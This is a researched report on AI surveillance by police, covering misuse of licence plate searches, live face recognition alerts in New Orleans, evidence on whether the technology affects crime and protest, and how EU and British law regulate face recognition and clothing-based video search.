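A city can promise residents that its police won't use licence plate data for immigration enforcement, but other agencies may still search the same data. Authorities from outside California ran more than 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's plate records, some for immigration purposes that state law forbids. In Illinois, a state audit found that Customs and Border Protection had gained access to plate data in breach of state law. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request showed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access, and the city covered its cameras.

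Police have also searched for people because of their views or complaints. The EFF found that agencies across the United States had logged hundreds of searches related to political protests between December 2024 and October 2025. In Akron, Ohio, police tracked a prominent activist who had criticised them, and entered "activist recording" as the reason. After a man filed a complaint against a deputy in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, deputies there searched for his car more than 100 times, allegedly in retaliation.

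The activist's case is easy to recognise because the person who ran the search recorded the real reason. If they had entered "inv" instead, the search would have looked like any other investigation. The known political searches are therefore probably a small part of the total, but nobody knows how small.

### Live alerts in New Orleans

Project NOLA is a private nonprofit network of more than 5,000 cameras in New Orleans, about 200 of them with face recognition, according to Schirm (2025). Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, runs it. Home and business owners pay from $20 a month for a camera on the network (Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*). When a camera detected a possible match with a watchlist, an app alerted police officers on their phones.

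A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use face recognition only for searches in specific violent-crime cases (Agaro, 2025, for the Electronic Privacy Information Center). Police nevertheless received live face recognition alerts for about two years. The alerts played a role in dozens of arrests, and the people arrested didn't learn of it.

Questions from The Washington Post led the New Orleans police to pause the alerts, at least officially, in April 2025, a month before the newspaper published its story (Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025)). The pause at first covered only the district that includes the French Quarter, then the whole city a few weeks later, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*.

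The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, then asked the council to make live alerts legal. Biometric Update reported that she cited the escape of ten inmates from the city's jail that May, after which Project NOLA used face recognition to track one of them. Lagarde told Michigan Public (2025) that he had been open about face recognition from the start. The council member behind the proposal withdrew it in August 2025.

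*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails that a privacy researcher, Matthew Wollenweber, obtained through records requests. According to the emails, officers were still sending Lagarde photographs in November 2025 so that his system could locate suspects. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaint, saying that such requests were not a "use" of face recognition. Wollenweber has received no later records, so Stanley's view that the practice continues is an inference.

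The emails also suggest that the watchlist had few controls. Wollenweber says Lagarde decides who goes on it, and that staff have added people because they appeared on social media as associates of a suspected gang member. Users shared passwords, which would make it hard for an auditor to tell who had run a search. Because Project NOLA is private, it falls outside many public-records rules, so most of what outsiders know comes from the police side of the correspondence.

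New Orleans had earlier turned down a records request from the ACLU of Louisiana by wrongly saying that its police didn't use face recognition. After the news site The Lens reported on the technology, the ACLU asked again and received nearly 50 pages of emails in which city police had asked the state police to run face searches (The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails on police use*).

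Evidence of rule-breaking in other countries is often weaker. The AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems*, a catalogue built from press reports, lists a reprimand for Finnish police after a unit allegedly used the American face search company Clearview AI to identify possible abuse victims. It also lists reports that Buenos Aires used children's personal data in a system for finding fugitives.

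### Council cameras in the north of England

British councils have begun to use face recognition for everyday disorder as well as serious crime. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026), a joint investigation with The Times, relied on freedom of information requests. Preston council had face recognition switched on in 130 cameras and North Tyneside in 193, and neither had consulted the public.

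North Tyneside uses watchlists on all 193 cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. Many of the cameras are in housing blocks, where they are meant to reduce anti-social behaviour. A council document also lists finding vulnerable people and tracking "suspicious persons and activity" as aims, and the second could cover almost anyone.

Preston council says it uses a watchlist on only one camera, to detect people it has banned from the town hall. That camera is in the centre where residents go for help with welfare benefits, so a banned person may set off an alert by seeking help. It is unclear from the council's answer why face recognition is on in the other 129 cameras.

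These councils may be acting lawfully, and nobody has shown that a resident came to harm. The concern is that a function built into an ordinary camera can start operating without a public decision. Councils may also be unsure whether they use face recognition. Three other councils told the website Comparitech that they did, then told Liberty Investigates that they didn't.

### Face scans by immigration agents

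American immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. When an agent photographs someone's face, the app searches government databases for a match and can return the person's name and immigration details. According to an internal document that 404 Media obtained in 2025, people can't decline the scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of American citizens.

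404 Media also reported testimony in an Oregon court case that the app had returned two different names for the same detained woman, both wrong. One case is not enough to estimate how often the app fails. But this error became public only because the woman's detention reached a court, and an agent who gets a wrong name on the street may never learn that it was wrong.

*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security document with plans to issue the app to local police. The AI Incident Database lists a report that the department's agents threatened to put legal observers of immigration operations in a "domestic terrorist" database.

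### Naming officials and strangers

Private individuals have used the same methods to identify the agents. Dominick Skinner, an activist based in the Netherlands, estimates that he and his volunteers have named at least 20 masked immigration officials. He told POLITICO that his team can use AI to reveal a face if at least 35 per cent of it is visible, according to Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers*.

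That claim deserves doubt. Cooper and Farid's unmasked images of senators often failed to match the senators' portraits, and an unmasked picture helped people misidentify the agent in Minneapolis. Skinner's estimate is his own and doesn't include how many of the names were wrong. James Lankford, a Republican senator, said agents "don't deserve to be hunted online by activists using AI". Techdirt argues that agents should not wear masks on duty, but rejects the activists' method because it will hurt innocent people.

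Private individuals can also search for strangers by face. PimEyes, a commercial search engine, takes a photograph of a face and finds other pictures of that person online. In 2024 two Harvard students connected it to camera glasses and a language model, which extracted names and other details from the pages PimEyes found. They did this to demonstrate the danger and didn't release the code, but all the parts were on sale to the public. The person in the picture would usually have no way of learning about the search, whereas police misuse leaves a log that someone might read.

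### Audits, discipline and cancelled contracts

Flock's founder, Garrett Langley, says the company has helped thousands of cities reduce crime, and accepts that people are right to ask about the downsides. He has promised closer checks on searches and data sharing, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona cities rethink Flock camera tech as officer misuse leads to resignations*. Police chiefs say the dismissals and arrests prove that their controls work. Goodyear's audit partly supports this, because it caught an officer after 36 searches, but the Lufkin officer's alleged total of more than 10,000 searches is evidence against it.

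Many local governments have decided that discipline isn't enough. Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock's cameras since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026). Chandler gave up 40 cameras the day after its audit found the first unexplained search in three years. Opposition crosses party lines. Of two Arizona cities that ended their contracts, one leans left and the other right (Gioino, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, 2026). In November, voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras.

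Misuse by officers was only one reason for dropping Flock. Los Angeles police declined to renew their contract in July because it gave Flock ownership of the data, Smalley (2026) reports in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. A city audit had also alleged that in two months the department investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen.

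Cancelling a contract with Flock doesn't always end the surveillance. Some cities have switched to rival companies, which privacy experts consider no better (Diaz, 2026, *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*). In Excelsior Springs, Missouri, police disclosed that Flock cameras were still recording drivers after the city had put bags over the cameras.

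## Does AI surveillance reduce crime, and what does it do to public life?

Police forces usually defend face recognition by counting arrests, such as the 962 that London's Metropolitan Police made with live cameras in a year. The count is good evidence that the cameras find wanted people but weak evidence that they reduce crime, because officers might have found many of the same people at home a week later. It also leaves out the arrests that the officers beside the cameras would otherwise have made elsewhere. Arrests also differ in how much crime they prevent. During the Croydon trial, the cameras found a woman who had missed a court date over an assault in 2004, and her arrest counts the same as that of a man wanted for a recent rape.

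The mix of offences is also in dispute. Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that police use the cameras mainly to arrest people for theft. The force stresses that more than a quarter of its arrests involved violence against women and girls, which is compatible with Garbett's claim.

Cameras could lower crime by helping police take active offenders into custody, or by making others expect to be caught. They could also just move offences to streets without cameras. To find the net effect, a researcher has to estimate how much crime there would have been without the cameras.

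### Croydon's fall in crime

According to the Metropolitan Police, crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent during the six-month trial compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. The Spectator Australia says deterrence probably explains the falls, since people offend less when they expect to be caught.

The force's announcement doesn't compare Croydon with anywhere else. The usual remedy is a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a similar place without cameras:

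$$\text{effect} = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

Here $C$ is crime in the area with cameras and $N$ is crime in the comparison area. If crime in a similar town centre fell by 8 per cent over the same months, the cameras would account for about 2.5 percentage points of the Croydon fall. If it fell by 12 per cent, crime in Croydon fell less than it would have without the cameras.

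The force picked Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime in a place chosen after a bad spell tends to fall whatever anyone does there.

The cameras were also off most of the time. The force made 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes, which implies about 100 hours of operation in a period of nearly 4,400 hours. The cameras could have cut crime at all hours by a tenth only if the effect of each operation lasted for days or the people arrested were responsible for a large share of local offences. Neighbourhood officers also attended every operation, and their presence could explain some of the fall. The force had not released its full evaluation when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* appeared, but it promised information in an annual report due around October 2026.

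### American cities that adopted it at different times

A much larger study does have comparison groups. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Police departments adopted face recognition in different years, so the researchers could compare cities that had it with cities that did not yet have it. In its simplest form, a regression of this kind is

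$$y_{it} = \beta F_{it} + \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the crime rate in city $i$ in year $t$, and $F_{it}$ is 1 if police there were using face recognition. The term $\alpha_i$ removes lasting differences between cities, and $\lambda_t$ removes changes that affected every city in a given year, such as the long national fall in violent crime. $X_{it}$ stands for other measured influences, $\varepsilon_{it}$ for whatever remains, and $\beta$ is the estimated effect.

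Felony violence and homicide fell in the cities that adopted face recognition, and fell more in those that adopted it early. The researchers found no sign that face recognition led to over-policing or to wider racial gaps in arrests for violent offences.

The design can't fully separate the effect of face recognition from the effects of anything else a police department did at about the same time. A department that buys face recognition may also buy cameras and plate readers or hire analysts, and the regression estimate for face recognition will include the effects of those changes unless the researchers measured them separately.

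When cities adopt face recognition at different times, a simple regression also uses early adopters as a comparison for later ones, which can bias the estimate. If the benefits in an early city are still growing, its crime keeps falling, so a later city looks worse beside it and the estimated benefit is too small. If the benefits fade, the estimate is too large. Newer methods compare adopters only with cities that have not yet adopted. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), a student thesis in economics at the University of Virginia, applies one of these methods to police face recognition.

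The larger fall among early adopters is also hard to interpret. These cities adopted face recognition before 2014, when it was far less accurate than it is now. They may have benefited from years of practice and bigger collections of mugshots, but they may also have had better-funded police departments that would have cut violence anyway.

The small number of searches is another reason for doubt. Detroit police, who used face recognition for violent crimes, made only about 100 requests in 2023, according to BridgeDetroit. If other departments searched as rarely, the results are unlikely to have changed a whole city's homicide rate. Detroit's use has dropped sharply since then, which allows a test. If the searches were preventing much violent crime, it should have risen there relative to similar cities.

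Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) compared 1,136 American cities in 2016 and found that face recognition widened the racial gap in arrests, with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. Their "doubly robust" method combines a model of which departments adopt the technology with a model of arrests, and gives a sound answer if either model is right. Thaddeus Johnson is a former police officer, and Johnson and Johnson argue in an essay for general readers that the technology isn't the real problem, but their record doesn't suggest that they publish only favourable results.

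The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The earlier one covered a single year, so it could not show whether the racial gap in arrests existed before police adopted the technology. The later one has a better design because it followed cities over time, but its finding on race covers only violent offences, so it would miss a gap in arrests for shoplifting or cheque fraud.

A student thesis on Chicago points the other way on violence. Gao compared crime before and after police there began using face recognition in 2013, and found a link with fewer vehicle thefts but none with homicide, robbery, assault or four other types of crime. With eight types tested at the usual 5 per cent level, there is about a one in three chance that at least one shows a link by accident:

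$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

The thesis covers one city without a comparison group, so it is weak evidence either way.

### Live cameras in Essex and South Wales

Essex Police commissioned a study of their live facial recognition cameras from Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge, who reported in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the study ran from January to June 2025 and tested, among other things, whether deployments affect crime. Big Brother Watch (2026), which opposes the technology, says the study found no noticeable impact on crime during or after a deployment.

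A result like that can mean that the cameras do nothing, or that their effect is too small to detect. Suppose a police force runs 40 deployments in places that average 10 recorded crimes on a comparable day. If the cameras had no effect, the force would expect 400 crimes. The standard deviation of a count like this is roughly its square root, here 20, so chance alone could easily move the total by 40 in either direction. A real fall of 5 per cent, or 20 crimes, would not stand out from that variation.

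Essex also used the cameras sparingly. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), an Essex Police document, lists 76 deployments, about 2.6 million faces scanned and 120 arrests. The Cambridge researchers paid actors to walk past the cameras, and the system recognised only 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist, compared with 89 per cent in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the same product. For every 100 participants of each race, it recognised about 10 more Black people than white people, so if the cameras do deter or remove offenders, Black offenders are more likely to be caught. Missing half the wanted people halves the chance of arrest, although deterrence depends on what offenders believe that chance to be.

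Earlier British trials provide even less evidence. South Wales Police ran 69 operational trials between 2017 and 2020, but researchers at Cardiff University could not quantify any effect on crime prevention, Computer Weekly reports. Karen Yeung and a co-author argue in the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* that London's ten trials from 2016 to 2019 focused on finding and arresting wanted people and ignored adverse effects. These trials can't be used to weigh benefits against harms, because nobody collected the data on either.

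### What the Home Office could put a price on

The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) gives a central estimate that a proposed law on police use of face recognition would produce a net loss of £0.5 million over ten years. The assessment puts no price on any benefit, so this figure doesn't show whether the technology wastes money. The only costs included are a small set-up team and £39,800 for the time three officers in each of 43 forces would spend reading the new guidance. The estimate leaves out the running costs of a new oversight body, which could be about £2.2 million to £7 million a year.

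The benefits it describes without pricing are mostly savings of police time. The Metropolitan Police estimate that staff costs per arrest are up to 25 per cent lower with live face recognition than with traditional methods. If the full saving held everywhere, the same staff budget would pay for a third more arrests:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.25} \approx 1.33$$

But "up to" describes the best case, and staff costs exclude vans, cameras and software. A deployment can also end without any arrests, as the railway police's London trial did. South Wales Police estimate that searching with recorded pictures cuts the time to identify someone from an average of fourteen days to minutes, though officers must still investigate afterwards.

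The department expects a clearer law to lead to more use, more use to more arrests, and more arrests to less crime. The British evaluations have not shown that last step. More arrests would also add to the costs of courts, legal aid and sentences, which the department can't estimate without better evidence on how well the technology works, according to its assessment. The government has not waited for that evidence. In January 2026 it announced that the number of live face recognition vans would rise from 10 to 50, and that it would spend £115 million over three years on AI for policing, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

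Some supporters think crime totals are too narrow a test. Bambauer, writing for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, argues that most criticisms leave out a comparison with ordinary detection and punishment, which also do harm. For example, an officer who is confident of finding a suspect again soon may be less likely to use force. This benefit is plausible, and researchers could test for it using police records on the use of force.

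### Unrest and face recognition in China

The best evidence on political effects comes from China, where the government treats preventing unrest as a central aim of policing. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between police or security bodies and companies that make face recognition. The episodes, which included protests, demands and threats, came from a database built from news reports. The contracts were selected from almost three million procurement contracts.

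Police bought more AI surveillance technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 episodes in a quarter, police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were barely higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, which suggests that officials were reacting to events. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

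Police buy face recognition where there is unrest, which makes the effect of the purchases hard to measure. A simple comparison would show face recognition and unrest together. If the unrest then died down, it might have done so without the purchase.

Beraja and colleagues got around this with the weather, which officials can't choose. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affected whether it broke out in a given prefecture too. The researchers took 18 weather measurements and let a statistical procedure select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then asked whether the same favourable weather produced less unrest where police had already accumulated more face recognition. Their model is

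$$U = \beta_1 A + \beta_2 W + \beta_3 (W \times A) + \text{controls}$$

where $U$ is unrest, $A$ is the police's existing stock of face recognition contracts and $W$ is how favourable the weather is, all in standard deviations. The controls remove lasting differences between prefectures and changes common to the whole country. With all controls, $\beta_2$ was 0.95 and $\beta_3$ was −0.27. One extra unit of favourable weather therefore raised unrest by 0.95 where the police had an average stock, but by only 0.68 where they had one standard deviation more.

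The table gives the same calculation for other things a prefecture might have had more of.

| One standard deviation more of | Cut in the weather's effect on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police face recognition | 28% |
| Police face recognition and cameras combined | 68% |
| Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 5%, not statistically significant |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 1%, not statistically significant |

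Beraja and colleagues describe the top two results more cautiously, as a quarter and a half. The bottom two rows test rival explanations. If well-run local governments bought more technology and also had calmer streets, purchases by hospitals and schools should have shown a similar effect, but they did not. If prefectures with recent unrest responded differently to the weather, the effect should have appeared in the last row, but it did not. Cameras without face recognition did not reduce unrest either.

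Given the standard error on the main result, the cut could be anywhere from about 2 to 54 per cent. In average weather, the stock of face recognition made almost no difference to unrest, so the finding applies to outbreaks in favourable weather rather than to the general level of protest.

Purchases of face recognition, unlike the weather, are not random, so a prefecture that spent heavily on it may also have detained more organisers or recruited more informants. Neither police hiring nor the promotion prospects of local leaders explained the result, but the researchers could not check everything. Their measure of unrest also depends on news reports. If well-equipped police are better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall further than real unrest. The researchers argue that Chinese censors generally leave local unrest alone, and they found similar results for protests,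 demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

### People who stay at home

Fewer protests could mean that police identified organisers and stopped them, or that people stayed at home because they expected police to recognise them. The Chinese study can't distinguish between these explanations. People who stay at home out of caution give up a freedom without any police action, so arrest records and complaints would not show it.

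Some officials also want the technology to deter crime. Britain's home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that her vision as justice secretary had been a version of Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". She was speaking about the criminal justice system, but a camera in a public square scans protesters as well as people on the watchlist, and both may change their plans.

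The size of the Chinese effect probably doesn't carry over to a country like Britain. A protester in China risks detention for protesting, while most people who walk past a British camera risk little more than a mistaken stop.

Surveys are a poor guide to how many people stay away from places because of cameras. Some people may say cameras would put them off a march and then go anyway, while others may deny being put off or avoid a street without thinking about why. Surveys can also miss the people who stay away. A University of Essex study, summarised by Jennings, collected 115 survey responses from the public and held 11 follow-up interviews, mostly in July and August 2025. Much of the fieldwork took place during live deployments, so people who had avoided the cameras were not there to answer. The researchers also read about 1,060 online comments, which were more critical and more concerned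 with rights than the answers they got in the street. Those comments are skewed the other way, because people with strong views are more likely to post.

Researchers could get better evidence by counting passers-by in the same street on days when police have announced a deployment and on ordinary days, and by doing the same at demonstrations. Essex Police announce most deployments several days ahead and say that avoiding one is not in itself a reason for officers to approach anyone. The force publishes the number of faces scanned, but that figure isn't enough on its own because it leaves out everyone who went another way.

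### What the public supports

In a Home Office survey reported in techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* (2025), two in three people supported police use of face recognition. Respondents thought it would help police catch criminals and find missing or vulnerable people, but they worried about misuse, hacking, false identification and the privacy of their data.

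Public support for police use of face recognition seems to have changed little. In a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, about 70 per cent supported its use in criminal investigations. But 46 per cent thought people should be able to consent or opt out. Live cameras don't allow this, so anyone who doesn't want to be scanned has to take another route.

The headline figure therefore leaves out a condition that many people attach to their support. The Home Office commissioned the survey and published it while seeking views on a law that it expects to increase police use, so the wording of the questions deserves scrutiny. Respondents must also have answered before the department disclosed, that same month, that the national search tool was biased. Ignorance can also lower support, since researchers writing in Policing Insight found that people's knowledge of the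 technology's accuracy was not always up to date.

National support doesn't establish local support. The Metropolitan Police claimed that most residents of Lewisham, in south London, supported live face recognition there, but Computer Weekly reported that the force's community impact assessment cast doubt on this. In the Essex study, trust was the strongest influence on support, and worry about privacy was the main obstacle. If that holds elsewhere, a force that misuses the cameras could lose support quickly, even with accurate software.

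### Video search and other generative tools

These estimates of crime and unrest are for face recognition alone. The American data end in 2020 and the data on Chinese purchases end in 2019, before police could search footage by typing a sentence or use a model to redraw a face. The polls on face recognition also don't show whether people would accept a search for everyone wearing a certain jacket.

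Tests of generative tools have measured accuracy and time saved, not effects on crime. Faster review helps only if detectives have time to follow the extra leads, and checking more wrong leads could use up the time saved.

The Chinese result is a reason to expect AI surveillance to affect protest more than crime. Cameras reduced unrest only when combined with software that could pick people out. Video search can also pick out people whose faces are hidden or who are not in a police gallery, for example by looking for a banner or a coat. This is an inference from how the tools work, not a measurement.

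Researchers may soon be able to run a better test, because the dates when American cities and counties dropped Flock's cameras are on record. They could compare crime in those places with crime in similar places that kept the cameras, much as Johnson and colleagues did for adoption. They would have to account for cities that switched to a rival company and separate the effect of the plate readers from that of the free-text search, which not every department used.

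## What do European Union and British laws allow?

The European Union regulates police face recognition through data protection law and the AI Act, which bans most live use in public places. Britain has data protection law but no equivalent of the AI Act. Its police also rely on general powers and their own policies, and the government is preparing a statute for England and Wales. Both systems developed around face recognition, and neither clearly settles what police may do with software that searches footage for items of clothing.

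### Live face recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some practices in Article 5 and sets conditions for a longer list of "high-risk" systems. One of the bans covers police use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. Remote biometric identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their bodily data with a reference database. This includes live face recognition with a watchlist, as well as recognition by voice or gait. "Real-time" includes matching after a short delay, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before matching the footage.

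The Act allows exceptions where live use is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. Police may use it to look for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to locate or identify a suspect or convicted person, but only for 16 kinds of offence, such as murder, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery, and only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison under national law. The list does not include ordinary theft, so it would not cover many of the arrests that London's police make with live cameras.

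Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law that permits live use, and that law may permit less than the Act does. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency police may start at once and apply within 24 hours, but if the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete all data and results. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and notify two regulators of each use. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone.

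The ban applies only to law enforcement. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces comes under data protection law instead. The Act does not apply to national security, and it does not count border checkpoints as publicly accessible places.

### Searching recordings afterwards

The EU's AI Act allows retrospective face recognition searches but classes them as high-risk. To search recordings for a particular person suspected or convicted of an offence, police must get approval from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, beforehand or within 48 hours. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to an offence, the threat of one or a missing person.

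A large exemption lets police make the initial identification of a potential suspect without approval, if they base it on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. The officer in the invented shop theft, who has a frame of an unknown thief and wants a name, would probably be exempt. Approval therefore matters mostly once police have a name and want to know where else that man has been.

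The Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although national law can lift this for police where it would be disproportionate. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers accepted 21 per cent of the hardest false matches. If two reviewers erred independently at that rate, both would accept

$$0.21 \times 0.21 \approx 0.04$$

or about 4 per cent. Real reviewers would do worse than that, because the same resemblance misleads both of them.

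These conditions are not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules by sixteen months.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on live identification by police, face scraping, and certain emotion recognition and categorisation | 2 February 2025 |
| Fines for breaking the bans | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, with an exemption for permitted police uses | 2 August 2026 |
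| High-risk rules, including approval for retrospective searches and the two-person check | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk rules for systems that public authorities already use, unless the design changes significantly | 2 August 2030 |

Until then, data protection law and national law govern retrospective searches. A police force that installs a system before December 2027 and does not change its design could have until 2030 to comply.

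### Scraping, emotions and categories

Article 5 also bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The wording targets the tool that collects the faces, and less clearly covers a police force that searches a database somebody else scraped, such as Clearview AI's. Data protection law has been more reliable against such databases. The Dutch regulator used it to fine Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, and Finnish police received their reprimand on the same basis.

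The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition to include inferring someone's intentions from biometric data. A street camera that flags people who seem aggressive is therefore legal, though classed as high-risk, while using the same software on warehouse staff is banned unless it is for safety reasons.

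Categorisation means using bodily data to sort people. The Act bans systems that do this to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, and also categorisation "in the area of law enforcement", a rather loose phrase. A private guard who set up Stanley's imagined alert for a Black man entering the neighbourhood would risk breaking the ban. The exemption might cover a police officer who did the same, although discrimination law would still apply.

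A company that breaks any of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, which weakens the penalty against the main users of live face recognition.

### Hungary and Italy

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament restricted assemblies such as Budapest Pride and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended a banned one. Attending a march is not among the serious offences listed in the Act. The Act's ban on real-time face recognition applies if police match faces while the march is under way, but not if they do so a week later. The conditions for later searches are among the rules that the EU postponed.

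Italy drafted a decree to use the exceptions, and the Commission objected before the government had adopted it. In July 2026 a Commission spokesperson said the EU did not want AI used for public control of people's daily movements, and called this a clear ban, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). Government sources replied that Italy would keep to the Act, and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote. The dispute also put two parties in the governing coalition, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, at odds for a week.

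Italy's cabinet approved a revised text of its face recognition decree on 4 August. Its new safeguards include checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archive, and deletion of images after seven days (il Giornale, *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie* (Vinciguerra, 2026) adds that the final version strengthened the privacy regulator's role and narrowed the use of face recognition after a crime, but left the basic scheme unchanged. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the country had switched on real-time face recognition by October.

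The Italian case suggests that the Act can change a national law before police use it. Regulators are less certain to notice a breach afterwards, because much of the supervision falls to data protection authorities that already struggle. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026) examined how police data protection rules work in all member states, and found problems with how the rules are understood and followed, the resources of data protection officers, and supervision.

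### A man in a red coat

If an Italian officer asks a vision-language model to find a man in a red coat, the search is not remote biometric identification under the AI Act's definitions. A coat is not a bodily feature, and the model compares the footage with a text description instead of a database of biometric data. The Act's ban and its requirement for a judge's approval therefore don't apply, whether the officer searches old recordings or sets a live alert. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices likewise treat sorting people by clothes or accessories as outside biometric categorisation.

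The answer can change if the officer clicks on the man and asks for the same person on other cameras, because the software may then compare build, hair or gait as well as the coat. The Act's definition of biometric data is wide enough to cover these because, unlike data protection law, it does not require that the data could identify one person uniquely. It is less clear whether the search counts as identification, and the Act's text can support either reading. The search links sightings of a man without giving his name, and the index of past footage is not a reference database in the usual sense. But an officer who can follow one man all day has singled him out, even without knowing his name.

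A search that judges people could also be high-risk for other reasons. If the officer asks for someone who looks ready to start a fight, and the model infers intention from posture, that is emotion recognition. If police piece together the man's movements over several weeks to assess his behaviour, the system may fall under a separate high-risk category for profiling in criminal investigations. A single search for a coat probably falls under neither category.

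Data protection law still applies to the plain search, because footage of a person police could identify is personal data. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police to have a legal basis and a specified purpose, and to use no more data than that purpose needs. They must also assess the risks in advance if these are likely to be high. Biometric data used to identify someone uniquely faces a stricter test, and may be processed only when "strictly necessary". The EU's Court of Justice enforced that test against France over the routine collection of fingerprints and photographs from suspects, as EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling* explains. Police had to show that no less intrusive method would do, a requirement that may never apply to an officer who stores no face template.

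Police need a national law and a judge's approval to look for a murder suspect's face in a live crowd. But they mostly need just a sound reason, which they write down themselves, to look for everybody in a red coat, although this means watching more innocent people with a less reliable clue.

### What British police rely on now

No British statute deals specifically with face recognition. Police in England and Wales use their common-law power to prevent and detect crime, within limits set by the Human Rights Act, equality law, and the Data Protection Act 2018, which allows them to process face templates only when strictly necessary. The Home Office concedes in its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) that these rules are hard to follow. A Croydon resident who wanted to understand the live cameras on their high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national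 guidance document, and the force's own policy and impact assessments.

The main court ruling came in August 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff whom South Wales Police cameras had scanned. The Court of Appeal found the force's use of the cameras unlawful. The force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Its data protection assessment was inadequate, and it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court did not require an Act of Parliament, and it rejected the argument that scanning Bridges had been disproportionate.

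Police could therefore meet most of the court's objections by writing better policies. Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped in London after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, later brought a judicial review of the Metropolitan Police's policy. They argued that it still left too much to officers' discretion, but the force won in 2026. As the law stands, the most detailed limits on live face recognition are in documents that the police write and can change.

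The rules are looser for face images than for older kinds of biometric evidence. Parliament has set out when police may take, keep and use DNA and fingerprints, and both have statutory oversight. The Home Office acknowledges that the rules for face images leave more room for discretion and provide no specific statutory oversight.

### The consultation and the bill

The British government consulted from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 on tools well beyond face recognition, including some that generative AI makes much easier to use. "Inferential" technology analyses a body and its movements. The Home Office's example is software that alerts police when somebody paces repeatedly at a known suicide spot. Other tools recognise objects, such as bags, hats and cars. The Home Office's example is a search of hundreds of hours of recordings for the route of a violent suspect in a jacket of a particular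 colour and style, which is almost the same as the search for the red coat.

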